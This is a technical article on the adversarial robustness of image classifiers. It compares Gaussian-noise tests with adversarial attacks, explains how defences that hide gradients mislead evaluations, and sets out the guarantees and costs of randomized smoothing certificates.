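‖x‖₂/√d is the RMS value of the input's components. For a mid-grey colour image with 3,072 values of 0.5, ‖x‖₂ is 27.7 and ‖x‖₂/√d is 0.5. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give an exact distance for this image. The order is the best possible, because an input is typically at a distance of this order from the decision boundary of a linear classifier with random weights.

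The proof shows that the network is nearly linear over the required distance. A simplified version, which follows the gradient continuously, has four steps:

1. The size of the output at x is at most a constant a.
2. The gradient of the output at x has length at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at or above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign changes.

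The third step depends on how much a random convolutional layer can amplify its input. Daniely and Mehalel bound this by splitting the input into separate frequencies, which a convolution does not mix.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) had used an isoperimetric inequality for rotations instead. Rotating the channels of the input has the same statistical effect as drawing new random weights for the first layer. Under the theorem's conditions, each label applies to a substantial share of the rotated inputs, so most of them lie close to one with the other label. The argument also covers ReLU networks of any width, but it doesn't show how to find the perturbation. The distance in the theorem also shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, not as the whole input grows, so the limit is weak for colour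 images, which have only three channels.

The 2026 theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limited growth in width from layer to layer and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The number of channels, including those of the input, must also be large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of positions, a condition that a three-channel photograph may not satisfy. Training can move the boundary, so the theorem does not give the adversarial distance of a trained network. It does show that small adversarial perturbations can arise without flaws in the training data.

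### A pocket of errors beside the input

Without a limit on the boundary's shape, even a noise accuracy of almost 100% does not rule out a very close error. Consider a classifier with 3,072 inputs that labels an image correctly, mislabels every other point within a distance of 5 from it, and is correct everywhere beyond that. An attacker can cause an error with an arbitrarily small perturbation. But with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, fewer than one noisy copy in ten trillion lies within 5 of the image, so no practical number of copies would reveal the problem at this σ.

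A sweep would expose this classifier, because nearly all copies fail at σ = 0.05, but even a sweep can miss a smaller pocket of errors. Suppose the errors fill a ball of radius 1 whose nearest point is 0.01 from the image. Weak noise does not reach the ball, strong noise overshoots it, and at intermediate levels the sideways part of the noise carries the copies past its curved surface. Copies are most likely to land in the ball at about σ = 0.0026, and even there fewer than one in ten trillion does. An attacker who knows the right direction can reach it with a step only slightly longer than 0.01.

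The pocket has to be very large before noise finds it easily. For a ball of radius R at distance D from the input, the highest error rate that any σ can produce is approximately

Φ(−√(2dD/R))

For this rate to reach 1% with d = 3,072, the radius must be about 1,100 times the distance. This matches the curvature condition of Fawzi and colleagues, where the required radius is also proportional to d · D. A boundary that looks flat in a two-dimensional drawing can still curve too much for a noise test to detect the errors behind it.

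The panda photograph may be a real example of a nearby error that noise rarely finds. An attack without a target label reached the label "indri" at a distance of 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "miniature poodle". If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.08 would have received that label. Ford and colleagues do not report how many did. If the share was much lower, the "indri" region is far narrower than a half-space, and the poodle errors did not indicate how close it was.

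To infer a minimum adversarial distance from noise accuracy, a tester therefore needs separate evidence about the shape of the decision boundary. Noisy copies cannot provide that evidence because they almost never land where a small region of errors would be.

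## What passing or failing a noise test says about adversarial robustness

A classifier can withstand almost all random noise of a given size and still fail on every image when an attacker chooses the perturbation. In *PRBench*, first posted in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 229 networks, covering seven datasets and ten architectures. The largest network, a vision transformer with ordinary training, labelled 98.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. It kept 99.3% of its correct answers under uniform noise of up to 8/255 per component, but its accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

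### What training on noise achieves

The next table compares four ResNet-18 networks from the same benchmark, trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Each noise score is the percentage of a network's correct answers that stay correct under Gaussian noise, with a limit of 0.03 or 0.10 on each component.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Noise score, limit 0.03 (%) | Noise score, limit 0.10 (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
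|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 96.16 | 44.20 | 0.00 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 98.69 | 67.40 | 0.00 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.32 | 99.23 | 83.42 | not listed |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.48 | 94.50 | 46.34 |

Training on Gaussian noise nearly doubled the noise score at the higher limit. Training on uniform noise also helped against noise, but it left adversarial accuracy at zero, both here and for all five transformers in the benchmark. Adversarial training improved both measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally makes a model robust to noise as well, but that training on noise does not generally make it robust to adversarial attacks.

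The distance formula for a flat boundary suggests why. The noise-trained networks were trained on perturbations of at most 8/255 per component, which for uniform noise gives an RMS size of 0.018. Such noise almost never crosses a boundary more than 0.07 away, about four times its RMS size, so training on it provides no reason to move the boundary any farther. An attacker with the same limit per component can move the image by up to 1.74, and adversarial training searches this whole range. If it pushes a flat boundary to a distance of 1, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would cross it only on a ten-standard-deviation draw.

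But the words "for free" hide a cost. The noise scores leave out every image that a network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training roughly triples the number of such images. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives approximately the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly in noise:

| Training | Limit 0.03 (%) | Limit 0.08 (%) | Limit 0.10 (%) | Limit 0.12 (%) |
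|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.2 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.0 |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.6 | 86.1 | 77.8 | 65.8 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 76.7 |

By this measure, the network trained on Gaussian noise is better than the adversarially trained one at the two lower limits and nearly level with it at 0.10. In the weakest noise, even ordinary training beats adversarial training by eight points. Adversarial training reduces the extra errors that noise causes, but it reduces total errors only if the noise is strong enough.

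Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training against noise, because adversarial training already gives such large gains. But for a camera with weak sensor noise and no attacker, training on Gaussian noise looks better by their own figures. Noise training is also faster. An epoch took 3 seconds with uniform noise and 30 seconds with PGD.

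### When training on noise does stop attacks

Noise training can produce high adversarial accuracy if the attack is small compared with the noise. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained a network to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. They generated 66 million training images of 60 × 60 pixels and computed every label from the curve, which removed scarce data and doubtful labels, two common causes of error.

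The network labelled 98.75% of clean test images correctly, but a PGD attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.15 cut its accuracy to 12.86%. After training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08, accuracy under the same attack was 92.84%.

The attack in this experiment was only 1.9σ long. Gaussian noise crosses a flat boundary at that distance about 3% of the time, so the noisy training images included many examples of the errors an attacker would exploit. Training noise would need a σ of about 0.9, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, to cover a perturbation of length 1.74 on CIFAR-10 in the same way. The CIFAR-10 networks that Ford and colleagues trained on noise already scored only 62.2% at σ = 0.25.

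Larger images also made the defence harder. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height, they also doubled the length of the attack to keep the change per pixel the same. The noise-trained network then scored 88.52%, and they do not expect the method to scale indefinitely. Ford and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation moderately improved adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Adversarial training did better on CIFAR-10, where they could compare the two methods.

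Anyone reporting a good noise score therefore needs to state the size of the noise and the size of the attack they are concerned about. The noise test gives some information about attacks a few σ long, but almost none about attacks dozens of σ long, such as those in *PRBench*.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Failing a noise test can be more informative than passing one, particularly when a defence appears to stop attacks. The defence may only hide its gradients, which prevents PGD from finding errors that still exist close to the input.

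The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways defences can interfere with the gradient. Some include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others change the network or the input at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. Others feed a network's output back into it many times, which can make the gradient shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

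Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to one of 8 levels, spaced 1/7 (0.143) apart, before a linear classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient with respect to the original image is zero almost everywhere. The gradient therefore gives PGD no direction in which to change the image, and the measured adversarial accuracy is about as high as the clean accuracy.

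Rounding pixel values leaves the errors just as close to the original image. If an attacker shifts every pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, in the direction that lowers the score, about 22% of the pixels move to the next level, assuming that brightness values are spread evenly between levels. Each of those pixels changes by 0.143, so the average change across all pixels is 0.22 × 0.143 = 0.031, the same as without rounding. To find the right direction, the attacker only has to compute the gradient as if the rounding step were absent.

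A noise test exposes this defence, because noisy copies cross the boundary at least as often as before.

Hidden gradients were once very common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but had no mathematical guarantee. Seven of them relied on hidden gradients.

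### Noise tests of defences that had already failed

Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise and found that none performed better than having no defence. The defences included rounding to fewer brightness levels, JPEG compression, random resizing and padding, and a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. Other researchers had already shown that these methods made attacks stall without removing the classifier's errors.

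The experiment also included a network trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.4. This network is a useful control because its higher accuracy on noisy photographs shows that the test could detect an improvement.

Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences on noise partly because the test is easy to run. It requires only ordinary runs of the classifier, whereas finding the exact distance to the nearest error is computationally intractable in general. By their count, researchers had published hundreds of papers on adversarial defences since 2014, but a third party had confirmed the reported results of only one. They also argue that errors on noisy images are themselves a security problem, because a system that fails under average disturbances will not be secure under ones an attacker chooses.

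The experiment shows that a noise test can detect hidden gradients, but not how often the test would wrongly reject a defence that works, because all the ImageNet defences in the comparison were known to fail.

A defence can also improve a classifier's performance under noise without making it secure. CVaR, a training method in *PRBench*, draws 20 random perturbations of each training image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the score under uniform noise with a limit of 0.10 from 61.65% to 78.62%. It also appeared to resist PGD, with 41.79% accuracy after 10 attack steps and 33.45% after 20, but accuracy fell to 0.0% under AutoAttack. A tester who used only noise and PGD would have seen clear gains on both and approved a network with no measured resistance to the stronger attack.

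### A working defence that fails in noise

The adversarially trained MNIST network from the previous section shows the opposite error. It resists small changes to each pixel, yet its accuracy in Gaussian noise is far below that of an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues tested both networks under several other random disturbances:

| Disturbance | Ordinary network (%) | Adversarially trained network (%) |
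|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9 | 78.2 |
| Pepper noise, rate 0.2 | 81.4 | 27.5 |
| Gaussian noise in 100 directions, σ = 0.3 | 63.3 | 47.1 |
| Random shifting of pixels | 89.5 | 93.2 |

Pepper noise replaces scattered pixels with an extreme value. It did the most damage to the adversarially trained network, which fits the thresholding explanation because a threshold doesn't protect against a pixel switching from one extreme to the other.

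The noise in the fourth row is restricted to the 100 directions in which the digits vary most. This shortens a typical noise vector from 8.4 to 3, but both networks did worse than in ordinary Gaussian noise. The noise in the last row moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, and here the adversarially trained network did better, so no single noise test would have given a fair picture of it.

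A strict rule that a defence must improve performance in Gaussian noise would reject this network, even though it came from the only paper whose robustness results had been confirmed by a third party, as far as Ford and colleagues knew. The rule assumes that moving the decision boundary away from an input in the worst direction also moves it away in most other directions. This is true of a flat boundary but not of a network that applies a threshold to every pixel.

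### When a failed noise test is proof

Noise can disprove a claim of robustness if it stays within the limit the claim covers. Suppose a developer claims that no change of up to 8/255 per component can alter the classifier's answer to an image. If uniform noise within that limit produces a wrong answer, the noisy copy is an adversarial example, and the claim is false for that image. This holds whatever the shape of the decision boundary.

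The MNIST network's errors in Gaussian noise do not contradict the claim that it is robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It was trained on changes within that limit, but noise with σ = 0.3 brightens about 16% of black pixels by more than 0.3. Uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 would have tested the claim. When the noise exceeds the claimed limit, a poor result is a reason to run stronger attacks, but it does not show that the claim is false.

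Noise within the limit also gives an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, because an image with even one failed copy cannot count as robust. This bound can be very loose. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 copies of each image with uniform noise of up to 8/255. The share of images with at most one failure puts adversarial accuracy at no more than 85.2% for the ResNet-18 with ordinary training and 82.2% for the adversarially trained one. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were 0.00% and 46.34%, respectively, so the noise bounds are correct but rank the two networks in the wrong order.

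### Average risk or worst case

Researchers disagree about which measure should guide development. Advocates of probabilistic robustness, including Zhang and colleagues, argue that many applications need the risk of an error to be acceptably low, not zero. Under a worst-case measure, a classifier fails on an image whether one in ten perturbations causes an error or one in a trillion does. That difference may determine whether a factory can use the classifier to sort parts.

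Security researchers reply that an attacker searches for perturbations rather than drawing them at random. Even if only one perturbation in a trillion causes an error, an attacker who finds it can use it again. A low average risk is reassuring only if nobody benefits from causing an error.

Some researchers consider even adversarial accuracy too forgiving, because it is an average over inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a score of 90% gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. To create such images, they gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained the network on the altered set. They kept the images for which the network had learned the wrong label, then searched for perturbations that made it predict the original label.

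Jung and Szyller chose images that they expected to lie near a boundary and deliberately mislabelled them. With a limit of 8/255, the search succeeded for 91.10% of these images in an adversarially trained network, while a conventional attack succeeded on only 36.82% of the ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. The 91.10% does not apply to ordinary images, but it shows that a network can be much weaker on some inputs than on average.

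The advocates' best reply is that preparing for the worst case makes a classifier less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-18's error rate on these images from 5.15% to 16.17%, so if no attacker ever appears, users get about three times as many errors without any benefit.

In the recent paper *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the emphasis on extreme cases. They generate several adversarial examples for an image and give less weight to those with a higher loss f. The weight is proportional to exp(−c·f), where c is a positive constant. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 receive 88% and 12% of the weight, whereas standard adversarial training would weight them equally. The method consistently improved probabilistic robustness in their experiments. It still searches for adversarial examples, so methods from worst-case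 research can help when training for average risk.

The *PRBench* figures show what the choice between two networks depends on. Under uniform noise of up to 8/255, the network trained on such noise misclassifies about 6.7% of all images, and the adversarially trained network 16.5%. Under AutoAttack, their error rates are 100% and 53.7%. If a is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the total error rates are

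noise training: 6.7(1 − a) + 100a

adversarial training: 16.5(1 − a) + 53.7a

The two are equal at a = 0.17. If all errors are equally harmful, adversarial training is the better choice only when an attacker alters more than about 17% of the inputs. If an error caused by an attacker is ten times as harmful as an accidental one, the threshold falls to about 2%.

This calculation favours the advocates of average risk when attacks are rare and their damage is cheap to repair. But it treats the attack rate a as fixed. A security researcher would object that if an attack works every time, more people will use it, and they will aim it at the inputs where an error benefits them most. A low current attack rate is therefore a poor reason to rely on noise accuracy alone where an adversary is possible.

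### Adaptive gradient attacks

The first test to run alongside a noise test is a gradient attack adapted to the defence. If the defence rounds the input, the attacker computes the gradient without the rounding step. If it changes the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. An attack designed for an undefended network tests only whether the defence blocks that attack, and the classifier may still make errors on inputs close to the original.

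The tester should also check that the attack has had enough steps. CVaR's accuracy fell by eight points when the number of PGD steps doubled from 10 to 20, which suggests that the search had not finished. Another check is to raise the limit on the perturbation's size until the attacker can replace the image entirely. Accuracy should then fall to zero, and if it does not, the attack is faulty.

Passing such checks does not prove that a defence has usable gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined five warning signs that researchers had begun to treat as a complete test. They found that the signs miss some cases of hidden gradients, and they were particularly concerned about defences that inject random noise into a network.

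### Attacks that use only the classifier's answers

A query-based attack, like a noise test, needs no gradient. It sends altered images to the classifier and uses the outputs to choose the next alterations, so it can find a region of errors that a noise test's independent random samples would almost never hit.

Comparing gradient attacks with query-based attacks can reveal a defence that hides its gradients. A gradient attacker knows the network's weights, so they should do at least as well as a query-based attacker, who sees only the network's answers. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a query-based attack succeeding where a gradient attack fails is a strong sign of hidden gradients. A defence that does very well against gradient attacks but only moderately well against query-based ones may combine a real improvement with hidden gradients.

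Preble and colleagues' study of networks with noisy activations shows why this comparison is useful. On pictures of clothing, with an attack limit of 0.10, correlated noise gave 54% accuracy under a gradient attack, compared with 26% for independent noise of the same average variance. Under Square, a query-based attack, the benefit of correlated noise was much smaller and appeared only at the highest attack strengths. This may be because the random activations misled the gradient attack. Repeating that attack with gradients averaged over many noise draws would help separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.

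### Several norms and a range of sizes

A network that resists one kind of perturbation may be weak against another. Besides the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, testers can measure perturbations with the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed components, and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. The MNIST network tolerates small changes to every pixel, but its 27.5% accuracy in pepper noise suggests that an attacker could easily defeat it by completely changing a few pixels. An ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.3 cannot reveal this weakness.

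Current guidance recommends testing several norms and many perturbation sizes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) criticises the common practice of running a fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, with one norm and one size limit. Two networks' curves of accuracy against perturbation size can cross, so their ranking at one limit may reverse at another. The paper instead proposes testing the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms with minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

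A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size limit from one set of searches. Suppose it finds smallest perturbations of size 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 for four correctly classified images. Three of the images then withstand the attack at a limit of 0.3, and one does at 1.0. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, groups of such attacks matched or exceeded AutoAttack for most defences at every tier of size limits, with a fixed number of queries.

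Results from different attacks must be combined image by image. If a gradient attack breaks 40 of 100 correctly classified images, and a query-based attack breaks 35, including 10 that the gradient attack missed, then together they break 50. Adversarial accuracy on this set is therefore at most 50%, whereas using either attack alone would give an upper bound of 60% or 65%. An image that fails the noise test also counts as broken if its noisy copy lies within the stated limit.

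## When Gaussian noise gives a worst-case guarantee

Randomized smoothing makes noise part of the classifier instead of using it only as a test. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of each input, runs the original network on them, and returns the most common answer. This vote has a worst-case guarantee that requires no assumption about the shape of the network's decision boundary.

### The radius formula

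If f is the original network, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + δ) = c ) is largest, with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move an input to change the vote. Suppose f gives the top label to noisy copies of x with probability at least p, and p is above one half. Then g gives that label at every point within an ℓ2 distance of

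R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

For p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ, which is also the distance to a flat boundary at an error rate of 1%. For the vote, however, this radius is a guaranteed minimum whatever the shape of the network's boundary.

If the tester also knows that no other label has a probability above q, the radius can increase to (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, it increases from 0.25σ to 0.77σ.

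*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had already proved a guarantee of this kind using the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a vote split 99% to 1%, its formula gives a radius of about 1.91σ. Cohen and colleagues' 2.33σ is the best possible, because any longer perturbation changes the vote of some network with the same vote shares. Li, Wang and colleagues also stress that the system must add noise when it is in use. Training on noise can raise p, but does not provide the guarantee by itself.

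### Why a half-space is the worst case

An attacker who adds a perturbation v to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by v. The proof for two labels looks for the network that loses the most votes from this shift:

1. The tester knows only that the region with the top label contains a share p of the cloud around x. In the worst case, this region contains as little as possible of the cloud around x + v.
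2. The shift multiplies the probability density at a point z by exp( v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖₂²/(2σ²) ). This factor depends only on how far z lies in the direction of v.
3. The region that loses the most therefore consists of the points that lie farthest in the opposite direction. It is a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to v, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. The shift brings the centre of the cloud closer to this boundary by ‖v‖₂, which leaves the top label with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖₂/σ). This share is above one half as long as ‖v‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

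For example, with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a perturbation of length 0.4 leaves the top label with at least 77% of the vote.

The random-phase sine term does not give a useful guarantee of this kind. Its components, unlike those of Gaussian noise, never exceed A in size, so even a unanimous vote gives no information about the network outside a cube with sides of length 2A. With 3,072 components, shifting each one by one four-millionth of A moves half of the noisy copies out of the original cube. If the network were wrong everywhere outside that cube, a perturbation of length 0.000014A could change the vote. Real networks are unlikely to behave like this, but a guarantee based only on vote shares has to allow for it.

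### A worked certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and choose the most common label.
2. Run it on n fresh copies and count how many receive that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound for p from the count.
4. If the bound is above one half, report the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

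Step 2 uses fresh copies because a label may be chosen for doing well by chance in one sample, and estimating its probability from that same sample could give too high a value.

If the classifier gives all 1,000 copies the same label, then p is at least 0.001^(1/1,000) = 0.9931 at 99.9% confidence. The radius is 2.46σ, or 0.62 at σ = 0.25. If ten of the copies receive another label, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

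| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound for p | Radius in units of σ | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

These are the largest radii that each number of copies can certify at this confidence level.

### Mistaking a noise test for a certificate

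The certificate applies to the vote over the network's labels for noisy copies, not to the network used on its own. In the earlier example, a classifier labels an image correctly but is wrong at every other point within a distance of 5. With σ = 0.1, 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly all lie farther away than that and receive the correct label. The vote is then provably stable within 0.38 of the image, but the original network is wrong about every altered image in that range. A developer who computes the radius and then deploys the network without the vote therefore has no guarantee.

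The formula needs a separate p for each input, not the average noise accuracy of a test set, because that average can be high even when every noisy copy of one image is misclassified. It also needs a lower confidence bound on p rather than the observed fraction of correct copies, since 1,000 correct copies out of 1,000 would otherwise give an infinite radius.

Discarding some of the noisy copies can also invalidate the radius. Suppose a program rejects nine out of ten copies because the network is not confident about them, and 90% of the remaining copies receive label A. Using p = 0.9 gives a radius of 1.28σ. But only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled A, and if the other 1% that were kept all received the same rival label, the formula supports a radius of only 0.49σ. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, found cases in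 a published confidence filter where the label changed inside the radius computed from the remaining copies. Clipping, rounding or denoising every copy in the same way after adding the noise does not invalidate the radius, because these steps become part of f.

An ordinary noise test does support a weaker guarantee for a system that adds fresh Gaussian noise to each input and returns a single answer without a vote. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, proved that perturbations of length up to ε can raise this system's average error rate by at most

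2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

If a classifier has an error rate of 10% in Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, its error rate under attack is at most 26% for ε = 0.1 and 78% for ε = 0.5. This bound applies to the average error rate over a test set, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful as ε grows. It does not cover the network without added noise.

Even a valid certificate does not show that the label is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that an image an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate for the wrong label, and warns that the word "guarantee" may give users a false sense of security. A classifier that gives every image the same label would also receive a certificate for every image. The certificate is still useful if the attacker's perturbation is known to be shorter than the radius, because the vote on the altered image must then match the vote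 on the original. Ordinary accuracy testing is still needed to measure how often the original vote is right.

### The cost of voting

Cohen and colleagues (2019) took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph using 100,000 noisy copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) took 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image using 10,000 copies and much larger networks.

Returning a label without a radius takes less computation. In the 2019 experiments, it took 0.15 seconds per photograph with 100 copies, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the leading label was not clearly ahead. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. The certificate limits wrong answers but not abstentions. An attacker can cause more abstentions with a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie.

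*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because a certificate can be wrong, even if the chance is typically below 0.1%. This chance is fairly easy to reduce. For a unanimous vote, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many noisy copies. The more serious problem is the number of network runs that smoothing needs, which deterministic methods avoid.

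*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports results for ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. Smoothing with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.5) certified correct labels for 56.08% of images, using 2,000 network runs per image. A deterministic method certified 35.0% with one run per image, though on a different network.

Their own method replaces the certificate with a check that needs less computation, calibrated on a sample of clean images. It takes 51 runs per image, 50 of them to choose the label. With this method, 56.11% of images passed, compared with 70.06% for full smoothing. Both figures include images with wrong labels. The trade-off for using less computation is that the method guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future images will pass the check after an attack has changed their label. The guarantee does not cover any particular image,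 so an attacker who can choose which images to alter might concentrate on the vulnerable ones.

### Certified accuracy in recent work

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It depends on how well the original network classifies noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks with Gaussian augmentation. Many recent systems instead pass each copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, before classifying it.

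The table shows results that Sun and colleagues report for such a system without further training, with accuracies in percent. They used 10,000 copies per image and 99.9% confidence.

| Dataset and σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
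| ImageNet, 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The zeros come from the limit on the radius, which is 3.20σ for 10,000 copies. At σ = 0.25, no image can receive a radius above 0.80, however robust the network is. A larger σ raises this limit but hides more of the image, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy at radius 0 falls by nearly 39 points between σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0.

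Choosing the best σ separately for each image would avoid some of this loss, but the attacker's perturbation could then change the choice. Sun and colleagues therefore choose σ with a second smoothed network and certify that its choice stays the same within the radius, which takes about 60% more computing time. After they adapted the classifier to the chosen noise levels, it certified 60.6% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. This is a compromise between the two fixed settings, since σ = 0.5 is better at the smaller radius and σ = 1.0 at the larger one.

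Training the classifier on the denoiser's most harmful mistakes gives higher accuracy. With σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 79% accuracy at radius 0, 74% at 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 56% at 1.5. In 2019, accuracy at radius 1.0 with the same σ was 37%. The new results come from 100 photographs, so each has a standard error of four to five points. The improvement since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance, but the five-point gain over the best earlier diffusion method at radius 1.0 could be.

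### Weak guarantees for small changes to every pixel

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels out of 255 each. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image equally, each value can change by less than one level.

The common ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations of length up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The system in the table, with σ = 1.0, has a certified accuracy of only 7.3% at a radius of 1.75 on CIFAR-10. Certifying a radius of 12.2 for the larger image would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the brightness range, even if the classifier gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label.

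Other noise distributions cannot remove this dependence on image size. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no smoothing method that uses only the vote's probabilities can certify a useful share of images beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, which Gaussian noise already achieves. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance in nearly every pixel has to grow in proportion to d, until the noise overwhelms the image.

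Cohen and colleagues reply in part that larger images remain recognisable in stronger noise. If the tolerable σ grew in proportion to √d, the certified ℓ∞ radius would not shrink as images got larger. But in the table, accuracy on ImageNet falls to 56.0% at σ = 1.0, and a limit of 8/255 requires more than three times as much noise. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* suggests collecting more information about the original network than its vote probabilities, which could support a larger radius without stronger noise.
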